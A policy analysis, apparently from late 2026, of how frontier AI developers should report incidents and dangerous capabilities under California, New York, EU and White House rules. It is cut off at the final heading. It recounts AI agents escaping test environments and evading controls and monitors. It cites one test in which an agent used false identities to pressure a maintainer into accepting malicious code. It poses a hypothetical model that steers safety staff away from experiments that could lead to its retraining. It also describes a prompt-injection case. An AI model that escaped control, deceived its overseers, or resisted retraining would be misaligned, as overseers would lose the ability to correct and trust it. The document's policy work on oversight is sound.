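A list of reportable incidents misses whatever its drafters did not imagine, and it can also bring in many trivial events. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorized real-world activity in 10 of 122 test runs in July, or about 8%, according to Eurasia Review. At that rate, the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed would have produced about 11,600 reports. Anthropic found three serious incidents in its first review. The British tests were unusual because the testers had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 8% is far too high for ordinary testing. But the comparison shows how much the number of reports could depend on how developers set up their tests.

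Arnold and Llerena would have developers report the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about risk. They suggest reporting events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety and security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a developer wouldn't have to prove either one.

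*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes that developers write a "national security case" before releasing a model, setting out why they believe it is safe. Any event that weakened a claim in that document would be an incident. If the developer claimed that agents could not reach the internet from a test environment, the first agent to do so would trigger a report, whether or not it caused any damage. This definition can cover events that nobody thought to list, and it gives outsiders a written claim to compare with what happened.

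The weakness is that the developer writes the claims and could promise so little that few incidents would contradict them, so the law would need to set minimum requirements for what the document covers. The proposal also ties the document to public release, which leaves out models that the developer uses only internally. Without a written baseline, a rule based on surprise would be very hard to enforce, since a developer can always say it wasn't surprised. Such a rule could also flood the recipient with reports, because new models often surprise the researchers working with them.

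Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the scope of required reporting by regulation, partly because some events will become less informative once people understand them. People learn more from the first escape from a test environment than from the fiftieth, though the fiftieth may be better evidence of whether developers are fixing the problem.

### Near misses, tests and internal use

The AI policy research organization GovAI published Zaheed Kara's policy brief *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* in September 2026. The brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. According to the brief, the public learned about the recent incidents from independent researchers, developers, hacked companies and government testers, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws.

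The recommendation on training and internal use matters more in Europe than in the American states. The state laws already apply to internal models, and they excluded the Hugging Face breach mainly because they require injury or materially increased risk. In the EU, a developer has a serious argument that the Act does not apply until a model reaches the market. Most of the 2026 incidents happened during tests, so European lawmakers would do better to settle the question in the Act than to rely on an official's interpretation.

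Near misses are harder to define because they depend on what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines incidents by their effects, so a near miss is an event that could have caused real-world harm but did not. In one of the British tests, an agent used false identities to pressure an open-source project's maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. This was a near miss judged by its effects, but it was probably a control incident under the federal definition, since the agent had already gone beyond its task. A law that covers control incidents will therefore cover many of the most informative near misses, even if it does not use the term.

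The objection about overload is strongest for attempts that a control stopped. A monitoring system might block thousands of forbidden connections in a day, most of them caused by a badly written instruction. Reporting each one separately would overwhelm a state office. It could also make careful developers look worse than careless ones, because a firm that monitors every connection will count far more attempts than one that monitors few.

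The objection is much weaker for agents that get through. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorized actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, and the author's own tally suggests more than 80 in all. Even 80 reports in four months is about 20 a month, which a small expert team could read. The true number is probably higher, since these are only the cases that became public, but it would have to be many times higher to make reading the reports impractical.

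A tiered system can handle much of the remaining volume. Arnold and Llerena suggest light requirements for a wide range of events, and more burdensome disclosures only for the narrow categories in today's laws. Developers could put less urgent events into periodic reports, which could be anonymized and aggregated. These reports could show, for example, that attempts to evade monitoring had doubled since the last model, without describing each attempt.

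Assigning an event to a tier is difficult because the developer will be tempted to choose the lower one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes a scale of warning levels for loss of control, from Level 0 for normal operation to Level 5 for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. A scale like this helps only if observable facts separate the levels. Whether an event was "serious" is easy to dispute, but logs can usually show whether an agent reached an outside system.

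### A model trigger

The draft below defines reportable incidents mainly by type of event. It adds a harm test for released products and a periodic report for everything less urgent. The dollar figure is illustrative.

> A frontier developer must report promptly when it knows, or has reasonable grounds to believe, that (a) one of its models materially contributed to a death, a serious injury or at least $1 million in damage; (b) a person or model gained unauthorized access to the weights of one of its frontier models; or (c) an agent that the developer or its contractor was training, testing or using exceeded its authorization and either affected a person or system outside its assigned environment, or disabled, evaded or falsified a control, monitor or log. Items (b) and (c) apply whether or not harm followed and whether or not an attacker directed the event. Behavior that a test was designed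 to elicit is exempt from (c) if it stayed inside the test environment. Every quarter, the developer must also summarize, by method, the attempts at (b) or (c) that its controls stopped, and describe any other event that contradicts a claim in its safety framework or risk assessments.

The Hugging Face breach would have qualified under (c) before the agents accessed Hugging Face, because they had already evaded the controls meant to keep them off the internet. Three hypothetical events are harder to classify.

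Suppose an agent in training tries 4,000 times to reach a blocked website, and the firewall stops it every time. The state laws would not require the developer to report this. Under the draft, the attempts would become one entry in the quarterly summary instead of thousands of separate reports. But if the agent had found a new method that would work against other developers' firewalls, those developers might not hear about it for three months. A developer could also hide an unusual method by grouping it with routine ones, so the recipient would need the power to ask for the underlying records.

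Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a web page, and a customer's coding agent, which runs on a developer's released model, follows them and deletes $3 million worth of the customer's data. The federal definition excludes this incident because an adversary directed the agent, and the damage is far too small for the state laws to apply. In Europe it might count as serious harm to property. Under the draft, the developer must report the incident once it learns of the loss. But if the attack cost each of 500 customers $10,000, the developer could treat the losses as 500 separate events and report none of them. The regulator would need a rule that adds together losses from the same flaw.

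Finally, suppose a developer uses an unreleased model to help plan its safety research. After two months, staff discover that the model's advice has consistently steered them away from experiments that could have led them to retrain it. The model never left its environment or altered a log. The developer could argue that it doesn't have to report this, because bad advice does not evade a control and its safety framework contained no commitment about the quality of the model's advice. Yet this may be the most worrying of the three events. The deception category in the state laws might fit better, but only if the developer accepted that the advice was deceptive and that it demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. An agency with the rulemaking power that Arnold and Llerena propose could add such events to paragraph (c) once it learned of a case.

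## Reporting dangerous capabilities found in testing

A developer may learn that a model is dangerous months before the model harms anyone. A report at that point could give a government time to prepare, for example by getting hospitals and power companies to fix weak points in their software. But the duty to report would have an awkward trigger, because it has to depend on a test result when nothing has gone wrong yet.

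Test results depend on how thoroughly the developer looks and which version of the model it tests. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how OpenAI measured the hacking ability of GPT-6 Astra before releasing it. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training. So it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws in the process. A less curious developer could have dismissed the perfect score as contaminated and stopped testing. These results came from the version of Astra meant for defensive security work, and the more restricted version for ordinary customers would probably have scored much lower.

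The report may itself be hazardous. A complete account of the Astra tests would include working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system. Kolt and colleagues warn that criminals could intercept such information, and suggest that developers send dangerous findings only to some government agencies. In *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) add that announcing a capability too early can alert people who want to misuse it. Even confirming a finding can be illegal, as when a researcher makes a controlled drug to check a model's recipe.

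### Fixed dates, releases and thresholds

A law can require developers to report findings at fixed intervals, before they release a model, or when a model crosses a threshold of capability or risk.

When developers report at fixed intervals, nobody has to decide whether a finding is serious enough to report, and if they all file on the same day, nobody has to go first. But a developer that makes an alarming discovery the day after filing a quarterly report can wait three months to disclose it, and may release the model in the meantime.

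Requiring developers to report before release informs the government before the public can use the model. This requirement doesn't cover models that a developer uses only internally, and a developer may keep a model in-house for months before releasing it. If the law allows developers to report on release day, the government has no time to prepare.

Reporting at a set threshold gets urgent information out fastest, but someone has to define the threshold. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead companies to report too much because they fear punishment for staying silent, or too little because they are unsure whether the law's protections cover a particular report.

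Lawmakers could adopt the thresholds in developers' own safety frameworks instead of writing a definition. But a developer with a cautious framework would then have to report capabilities that its rivals could lawfully keep quiet about, and the disadvantage of going first would return. Developers can also rewrite their frameworks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if less careful developers carried on.

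### The 2023 executive order and two proposals

The US government first required developers to report test results under President Joe Biden's October 2023 executive order. According to Kolt and colleagues, the order initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the state laws later used, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on genetic sequences. Developers had to tell the federal government about their training activities, who held the models' weights, and the results of *red-team testing*, in which testers deliberately try to bring out dangerous behavior. The order left the exact content and form of these reports to later rules.

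The order's legal basis was weak. O'Brien and colleagues explain that it relied on a section of the Defense Production Act that the government had previously used only for limited surveys of the defense industry. They doubted that this section could support a complex reporting duty with no end date. They also doubted that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that received the reports, could share them widely enough with other agencies. In September 2024 the Bureau proposed making the reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months.

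Two proposals from 2024 describe what a more durable system might look like. In one, Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other participating developers and independent experts. In cybersecurity, this would include evidence that a model can find and exploit software flaws, write malware, deceive people into giving up access, or copy itself. Developers would share details of how they trained the model only with governments.

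O'Brien and colleagues concentrate on what happens after the report. They divide the participants into finders who discover a capability, a coordinator who receives and sorts the reports, and defenders who can act on the danger. Finders include outside testers and independent researchers as well as developers. They expect most early reports to come from 5 to 10 companies, and they estimate that a coordinating office could handle 100 to 1,000 reports a year for about $8 million, so cost is not much of an objection. *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security*, a companion piece from IAPS, the policy institute behind the proposal, recommends that Congress give the coordinator's job to the Bureau of Industry and Security and require developers to report their test results to it.

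One of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios closely resembles what happened with Astra two years later. Partway through training, a developer finds that its model can discover and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure by itself. It tells the coordinator, who alerts the cybersecurity agency CISA. After CISA confirms the result, federal agencies and the developer use the model to find flaws and get them fixed. When a hostile country builds a similar model a year later, its attacks achieve very little. If the developer had waited until release to report it, the agencies would have lost much of their head start.

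### What the laws now require

SB 53 does not treat a dangerous capability finding as a critical safety incident. This is odd, because the California Legislature justified incident reporting partly as a way for the government to respond when dangerous "advanced capabilities emerge". Such findings instead fall under two other duties, which apply only to large frontier developers.

The more important duty is to send Cal OES a summary, every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from a developer's internal use of its models. The developer may choose another reasonable schedule if it informs Cal OES in writing. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Under the final law they are confidential, and only staff with a specific need to know may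 see them.

That secrecy makes sense for a document that might help an attacker, but it may also keep the information from people who could act on it. The clause that lets Cal OES forward incident reports to other agencies does not mention internal-use summaries, and the office's yearly report covers only incidents. If a summary showed that a model could break into well-protected computers, it is unclear whether Cal OES could tell CISA.

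SB 53 also requires developers to publish a transparency report by the day they deploy a new model. A large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The developer may redact details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it explains the redactions where it can and keeps the full text for five years. Giving a model to outsiders mainly for testing doesn't count as deployment, so a developer can have outsiders test a model for months before it has to publish the report.

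New York's version fixes some of these problems. Under the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), large developers must send DIGIT the same kind of summary every three months, or on another schedule DIGIT agrees to. DIGIT may share the summaries with other government bodies, where they remain exempt from public records requests. Its yearly report, starting in 2028, can include anything it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, not just incidents.

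In the EU, developers that have signed the Code of Practice must give the AI Office their main report, the Safety and Security Model Report, before placing a model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. The report must explain how the developer identified, analyzed and reduced the systemic risks. Under the Code, developers should also update it if new evidence undermines their conclusion that the risks are acceptable. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the test for systemic risk. Since the Act presumes that a model meets this test if it was trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, that notice may reveal little about what the model can do.

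These laws have adopted parts of the 2024 proposals. O'Brien and colleagues complained that employees had no whistleblower protection and that there was no clear place in government to send voluntary reports on capabilities. California has since protected safety employees and opened a confidential channel for developers' risk summaries. New York can forward summaries, which is a small step towards a coordinator. But neither state sets a prompt deadline for reporting a dangerous finding or requires agencies to organize a response, and no federal statute has replaced the 2023 order. The gap may matter most in biology. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, government and industry have well-developed ways to share information about cyber threats but no established way to share it about biological ones.

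### The case of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's safety framework sets a "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. A model reaches this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It had come to that conclusion the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model during training and testing. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. On September 1,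 OpenAI confirmed that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so.

No rule in force required OpenAI to tell a government immediately on either date.

| Rule | August 7: OpenAI cannot rule out Critical | September 1: OpenAI confirms Critical | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incident report | None, because no critical safety incident had occurred | None, for the same reason | California Legislature |
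| SB 53, internal-use summary | Any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use goes into the next scheduled summary | The new assessment goes into the next scheduled summary | California Legislature |
| SB 53, transparency report | None until deployment | Due by the day of deployment | California Legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | Not yet in force; would have required a scheduled summary to DIGIT | Not yet in force; would have required a scheduled summary to DIGIT | New York State Senate |
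| EU Code of Practice | No model report until OpenAI places Astra on the EU market | Model report due before any EU release | BCLP |
| 2023 executive order, if still in force | Red-team results to the federal government, with no clear deadline | The new results, with no clear deadline | Kolt and colleagues; O'Brien and colleagues |

The internal-use summary comes closest to covering the finding, though OpenAI could argue about whether it applied. OpenAI's evaluations measured what Astra could do, whereas the summary required by SB 53 covers assessments of the catastrophic risk from using a model internally. That argument would be weak by September 1, because OpenAI itself wrote that an unauthorized attack by the model was a danger during internal development as well as after release. Even if the summary had to include the August assessment, it might have arrived very late. If OpenAI filed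 every three months and had sent its previous summary on August 6, the next would have been due on November 6. At the beginning of September, OpenAI was planning to release Astra "soon."

OpenAI said on August 7 that it would work with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organizations to test Astra. Some officials presumably learned more from this than the public did. But OpenAI did not name the agencies or say in either announcement whether it had formally notified any government. Axios reported the same day that the Trump administration was still developing a process for evaluating models before release. Officials had briefed some companies that week, but they still didn't know how to engage the government or how long a review would take.

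OpenAI told the public within a day of reaching its conclusion, much sooner than the law required it to tell anyone. Developers probably find it easier to disclose a dangerous capability voluntarily than an incident. A customer who reads that a model can break into well-protected systems may conclude that it is the most capable one available, whereas an escaped agent only makes the developer look careless.

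The finding still put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The company delayed parts of Astra's development and release and limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the new safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. A rival that had not classified its equally capable model as Critical could offer customers service with fewer interruptions. A law requiring every developer to report its findings would reduce this disadvantage only if developers also had to use similar thresholds and tests.

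The Astra case also shows that the wording of a threshold affects how soon a developer must report. OpenAI took 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to confirming it. A rule based on confirmation would have let OpenAI wait those 25 days before telling the government, even though it was already worried enough to stop some of its own work. Such a rule would also give developers a reason to delay their final evaluations. A rule that applies as soon as a developer can't rule out a dangerous level would produce some false alarms, but they would do little harm if the reports were confidential.

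### The incentive not to test

If developers must report only the dangerous capabilities they find, they can avoid reporting by not testing. Suppose a test costs a developer 1 to run, and knowing the result is worth 3 because the developer wants to find problems before its customers do. There is a 30% chance that the test reveals a dangerous capability, which would cost the developer 6 in delays and new safeguards. The average cost of testing is 1 + 0.3 × 6 = 2.8, which is less than 3, so the developer runs the test. Now suppose a new law requires the developer to report the finding, and reporting costs it another 4. The average cost rises to 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4, which is more than 3, so the developer doesn't test. These numbers are invented, but Kolt and colleagues worry about this effect.

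OpenAI investigated Astra thoroughly even though no law required the tests it ran. Developers have commercial reasons to measure hacking skill, since it overlaps with the programming skill they sell. They have less commercial reason to test whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so a reporting duty is more likely to discourage those tests.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they manage the risks of internal use. The state can seek fines if they don't follow those frameworks. But according to the Assembly committee's analysis, the law prescribes no particular standards for these disclosures. A developer could therefore promise only a few easy tests. The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" the developer made, so a developer that made none apparently has nothing to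 send.

The most direct way to deal with this is to require a minimum amount of testing, as the EU already does. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, notes that the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to evaluate them for systemic risks. A provider that skips these evaluations is therefore breaking the law. In the worked example, any penalty above 1 for skipping the test would make the developer run it.

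The harder problem is deciding what counts as an adequate test. A developer could satisfy a loosely written rule with a test that has almost no chance of finding anything. A strict list of approved tests would soon be out of date, as Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench suggests. People interviewed by O'Brien and colleagues thought current tests missed important risks, and said that a test designed for one company's model may not work easily on another's. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) calls finding the best methods "an evolving challenge". O'Brien and colleagues suggest it may be easier to standardize which capabilities developers must test for and what a test report must contain. A law could also require developers to test models with their refusals reduced and with the tools a serious attacker would have.

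Periodic reports make it harder for developers to hide a lack of testing, provided that they have to file even when they have found nothing. Each report should list the dangers the developer tested for, the version of the model it tested, how much effort it put into the tests and which tests it skipped. A regulator could then see, for example, that four developers had tested whether their models could help with biological weapons and a fifth had not. Careful developers could show that they had looked for dangers and found none. A small amendment to SB 53 could achieve much of this by requiring a summary each quarter, whether or not the developer had made an assessment.

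These reports would not overwhelm a regulator. The chairs who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, according to *AI Act Documents*, from the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act. Even 15 developers filing quarterly would produce only 60 reports a year. Developers could report anything more urgent in a separate, prompt notice. The deadline for that notice would start running when a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold set in law. For Astra, it would have started by August 7.

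Neither remedy shows whether the developer tested well, which is the best argument for outside evaluators. They can run tests the developer would rather avoid and notice when its own tests were too easy. But the developer usually chooses and pays them, and decides how much of the model they can examine. O'Brien and colleagues found no clear way to settle a disagreement between an evaluator and a developer about how serious a finding is. Outside testing also creates its own risks, as the open internet connection at Irregular showed.

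California's SB 53 gives outsiders a weaker role than an earlier version did. The July 2025 version required yearly outside audits, starting in 2030, of whether developers followed their own safety protocols. According to the committee's July analysis, *SB 53*, the 2030 start would give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September, lawmakers had removed the audits and taken contractors out of the whistleblower protections. An outside evaluator who finds a dangerous capability that the developer dismisses therefore has less protection under SB 53 than a safety employee who finds the same thing. Extending the protections to evaluators, and letting them report directly to the state, would make it much riskier for a developer to ignore their findings.

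## Choosing who receives the reports

In October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department, the Philadelphia police, the Super Intelligence Force and the public what its models had done during testing. The State Department could check its website, and the police could drop a false lead, but neither could warn other developers or judge whether the models were becoming harder to control. Legislators who name a single recipient have to decide which of these tasks matters most, or let the recipient pass the report on.

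Possible recipients differ in how quickly they can act, how well they would understand a technical report, whether they can keep it confidential, and whether they can punish the developer that sent it. The power to punish is the hardest to judge, because it makes both hiding an incident and describing one candidly riskier. Aviation avoids this problem by having pilots send confidential reports to NASA, which cannot punish them.

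Confidentiality reduces the disadvantage of going first, since customers won't leave a developer over a report if they don't know who filed it. But it can also remove much of the benefit of reporting. In the five-developer example, each developer gains 12 from reading the other four reports. If all five report to an office that passes nothing on, each loses 2 and learns nothing, so each ends up at −2 instead of the 0 it would have had if nobody had reported. The government would know more, but the developers would have a fair complaint. A good recipient therefore keeps the sender's name confidential and shares the lessons from each report with the other developers.

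The table below compares eight possible recipients. Some entries are judgments, because DIGIT does not start receiving reports until January 2027 and Cal OES has had little chance to show what it can do.

| Recipient | Can it act quickly? | Would it understand the report? | Can it keep the report confidential? | Can it punish the sender? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Yes, in a physical emergency | Uncertain | Yes, by statute | No, but the Attorney General can sue large developers |
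| DIGIT | Untested | Untested | Yes, by statute | It can fine unregistered large developers; the Attorney General handles the rest |
| EU AI Office | It can demand more information, but is not an emergency service | Probably | Yes, by statute | Yes, through Commission fines |
| CAISSI, the US testing center | No emergency role | Yes, but it is very small | Partly; its independence is in doubt | No |
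| NSA and CISA | Yes, against a cyberattack | Yes on hacking, less so on model behavior | Largely | No general power over AI developers |
| Industry body | Yes, in warning its members | Yes | Yes, by contract | Only by excluding a member |
| Affected third parties | Yes, on their own systems | Well enough to protect themselves | Only if they agree to | Yes, by suing |
| The public | Slowly | Yes, through outside experts | No | Yes, by changing supplier or pressing politicians |

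### What happens to a report after a state receives it

Cal OES coordinates the state's response to disasters, so it knows how to reach police and hospitals. It may have more trouble telling an alarming report about an AI agent from a trivial one. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* includes how to triage AI incident information among the choices California makes in implementing SB 53. One of the paper's writers has since joined Cal OES, so the office is gaining some expertise.

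Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York gave DIGIT more freedom than California gave Cal OES. DIGIT can share incident reports with other government bodies at its discretion, and it can write rules that require developers to report or publish more. The California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, a state listing, gives the due date for California's first yearly summary.

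| Channel | Public records requests | Onward sharing | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES | Exempt, including internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports | Legislature, Governor, federal government and "appropriate state agencies" | Anonymized yearly summary, first due January 1, 2027 | California Legislature; California Office of Emergency Services |
| DIGIT | Exempt | Other government bodies, at its discretion | Anonymized yearly report from January 1, 2028 | Morrison Foerster |
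| EU AI Office | Confidential, subject to the EU's general rules on access to documents | Other EU authorities, and regulators in countries with a confidentiality agreement | No regular incident summary required | AI Act as adopted, Article 78 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not a public body | Member companies, for safety and security uses only | None required | Frontier Model Forum |

California's list of permitted recipients leaves out foreign governments, and "appropriate state agencies" probably means California's own. If so, Cal OES could send a report to the federal government but not to New York's DIGIT. The text published by the California Legislature also requires officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity before forwarding a report. That is sensible when the report describes an unfixed flaw, but a cautious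 official could treat it as a reason to forward nothing.

The first California summary may be very short. It covers only critical safety incidents that Cal OES has reviewed, and the office decided that the best-known incident of 2026 did not qualify. If the summary has no entries, legislators will have good evidence that the definition is too narrow, since developers disclosed so many incidents elsewhere.

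In Illinois, the Attorney General also receives incident reports, so a developer must describe its failure directly to the state's lawyers and will probably be more guarded in doing so.

Arnold and Llerena are more concerned about the summaries of risk from internal use. They find it confusing that some states restrict what officials can do with these, and give the example of a summary kept within an Illinois agency. Most of the work is in producing a summary, so they argue that a state should share it with anyone who can use it, provided it stays confidential. A summary might describe a model that repeatedly deceived its developer without causing a reportable incident, and federal officials would probably want to read that more than most incident reports.

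### Finding a federal recipient

Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on national security and loss of control, because states often lack the resources, expertise and political legitimacy. It is less clear which federal office should receive the reports, and developers' own promises don't settle it. When the Future of Life Institute compared their policies in 2025, Anthropic had promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the company's second level of protection. Google DeepMind aimed to inform "appropriate government authorities" of a serious unmitigated risk. The Institute found no such commitment from OpenAI or Meta.

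CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the natural choice for technical understanding. This small division of the Commerce Department tests AI models, but it has only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

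Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others think the arrangement could bring the center attention and money. A developer deciding whether to be the first to report can't tell whether officials would judge its report on technical or political grounds.

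The NSA and CISA are better equipped to deal with an attack in progress, and the October practices invite developers to report incidents and near misses to them. In June, President Trump ordered the Treasury Secretary to work with both agencies on a clearinghouse that finds software flaws and coordinates repairs (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). In July, the White House said the government would bring AI developers and providers of essential services together to share information about flaws that advanced models find (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026).

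This work concerns flaws in software more than the behavior of models. If an agent escapes through a flaw in a web browser, the clearinghouse can help get the browser fixed, but it isn't responsible for finding out why the agent tried to escape. CISA's position is also uncertain. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted in early October that the agency had no visible part in the task force. Less than two weeks later, however, it helped write the voluntary practices.

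U.S. Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* in July to improve the tracking of AI security and safety incidents. Until Congress passes a similar law, no AI statute specifies who may read a developer's report to a federal office or use it against the developer, although general public records law exempts confidential business information from disclosure.

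### The White House channel

On October 9, the Super Intelligence Force declared disclosure mandatory, as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. The task force called notification and repair a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. TVN24 reported that it also expected developers to work with the owners of affected systems and cooperate fully with federal and state law enforcement.

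Stan (2026) points out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the task force has no statutory authority. Even President Biden's 2023 order on test results invoked an existing law.

Developers may comply anyway, because the task force's leaders hold power in their other jobs. Andrew Ferguson, one of the four, chairs the FTC, which is investigating the whole industry. MeriTalk reports that Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, says Americans want to know that the government is "the cop on the beat". A developer that reports to the task force may be giving information to an investigator, even though the task force can't impose a fine.

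The task force made its demand before it had a system for receiving reports. Emil Michael, a vice chair of the task force, is designing one, which Stan describes as an early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. Clayton wants the system to help companies and agencies identify harms and coordinate their responses.

On November 12, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of Bloomberg's reporting, says he was working on the protocols with AI companies, and that officials also proposed temporary limits on liability. At the same meeting, the task force discussed how to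 get banks, energy companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks on them (Constantin, 2026, *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*). The government could learn from such reports about incidents that developers had missed or hidden.

On December 3, the task force met companies that had signed the White House's voluntary AI accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they agreed on, which cover outside auditors, internal controls and board committees but not a reporting channel. The task force's recommendations are due in February 2027, 120 days after it began work.

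Michael's most important decision may be whether the FTC can use the reports developers send him. Lawyers will write the reports if it can, but if it can't, developers could use the channel to put evidence beyond an investigator's reach. A reasonable compromise would bar the FTC from using the report itself as evidence but let it obtain the same logs by other means.

### Telling other governments

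An AI agent that escapes in California can do damage in another country within minutes. The EU's AI Office is well placed to receive reports about such incidents because its main job is supervising advanced models, and it can ask for more information when a first report lacks detail. Article 78 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. But it allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, where necessary, with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality.

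Arnold and Llerena see this as an opportunity for the United States, since the AI Office may soon hold information that American officials lack. They also recommend drawing on the expertise of the UK's AI Security Institute. Article 78 permits sharing but does not guarantee it, and it refers to foreign *regulatory* authorities. Neither CAISSI nor the Super Intelligence Force is a regulator, so the two sides would first have to settle which American office could sign and honor an agreement.

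The incident channel that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on in September 2026 would have to work with much less trust. Neither government is likely to send the other a detailed account of its most advanced models, so the channel is best suited to short, urgent warnings. If an AI agent escaped from an American developer and attacked a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might think the United States had ordered the attack. They would need to know quickly that nobody had, and which internet addresses to block.

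Even a short warning depends on somebody telling the government first, which is why Lee and Hedlin doubted the channel's value. The United States doesn't yet have a system for this, though Michael is designing one. Without it, Washington might learn of the attack from Beijing.

### Rivals, victims and the public

Rival developers are the recipients most likely to understand a report. But the agreement six companies signed through the Frontier Model Forum covers only weaknesses in models, threats to them and dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or acting autonomously.

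Irregular's accidental internet connection would not fit clearly into any of them, because the fault lay in the test environment. A developer could report what its agent did next as a sign of dangerous autonomy, but it could also report nothing, because the agreement is voluntary.

Companies that receive information may use it only for nine listed purposes, all related to safety and security, such as evaluating models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The limits are meant to stop companies from using a rival's warning to improve their own products, but that may be difficult in practice. An engineer who learns that a rival's new model can find flaws in well-protected software also learns that such a model is possible, and will know this when planning their own company's next model.

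Antitrust law also discourages competitors from discussing unreleased products or agreeing on when to sell them. If one developer warned the others about a dangerous capability and they all delayed similar models by three months, the delay might be the safest response, but customers could see it as a conspiracy to restrict supply. A small group that learns about flaws first also has an advantage over developers outside it. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with other companies. The Frontier Model Forum plans to admit more developers and to explore sharing with governments.

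The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share information about digital threats with each other and the government, and it provides an antitrust exemption for these exchanges. CNA reports that the law is due to expire in December 2026. Without the exemption, a developer's lawyers would have another reason to advise against warning a rival.

Victims need faster notice, with less explanation. A company that knows an agent has its passwords can change them without knowing how the developer trained the model. But victims can also sue, so a developer has a reason to delay this notice, even though it would do the most to limit the damage. The law should require it separately from any report to the state, because the office that receives the report may not know whom to call.

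The public should also learn about incidents, though usually last. Arnold and Llerena want governments to have the power to warn vulnerable companies and publish information where appropriate, since most outside experts don't work for a government. Once companies have fixed the flaw that allowed an escape, a confidential office could publish the method without naming the developer, so that rivals outside the Forum could learn from it too.

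### Routing one incident

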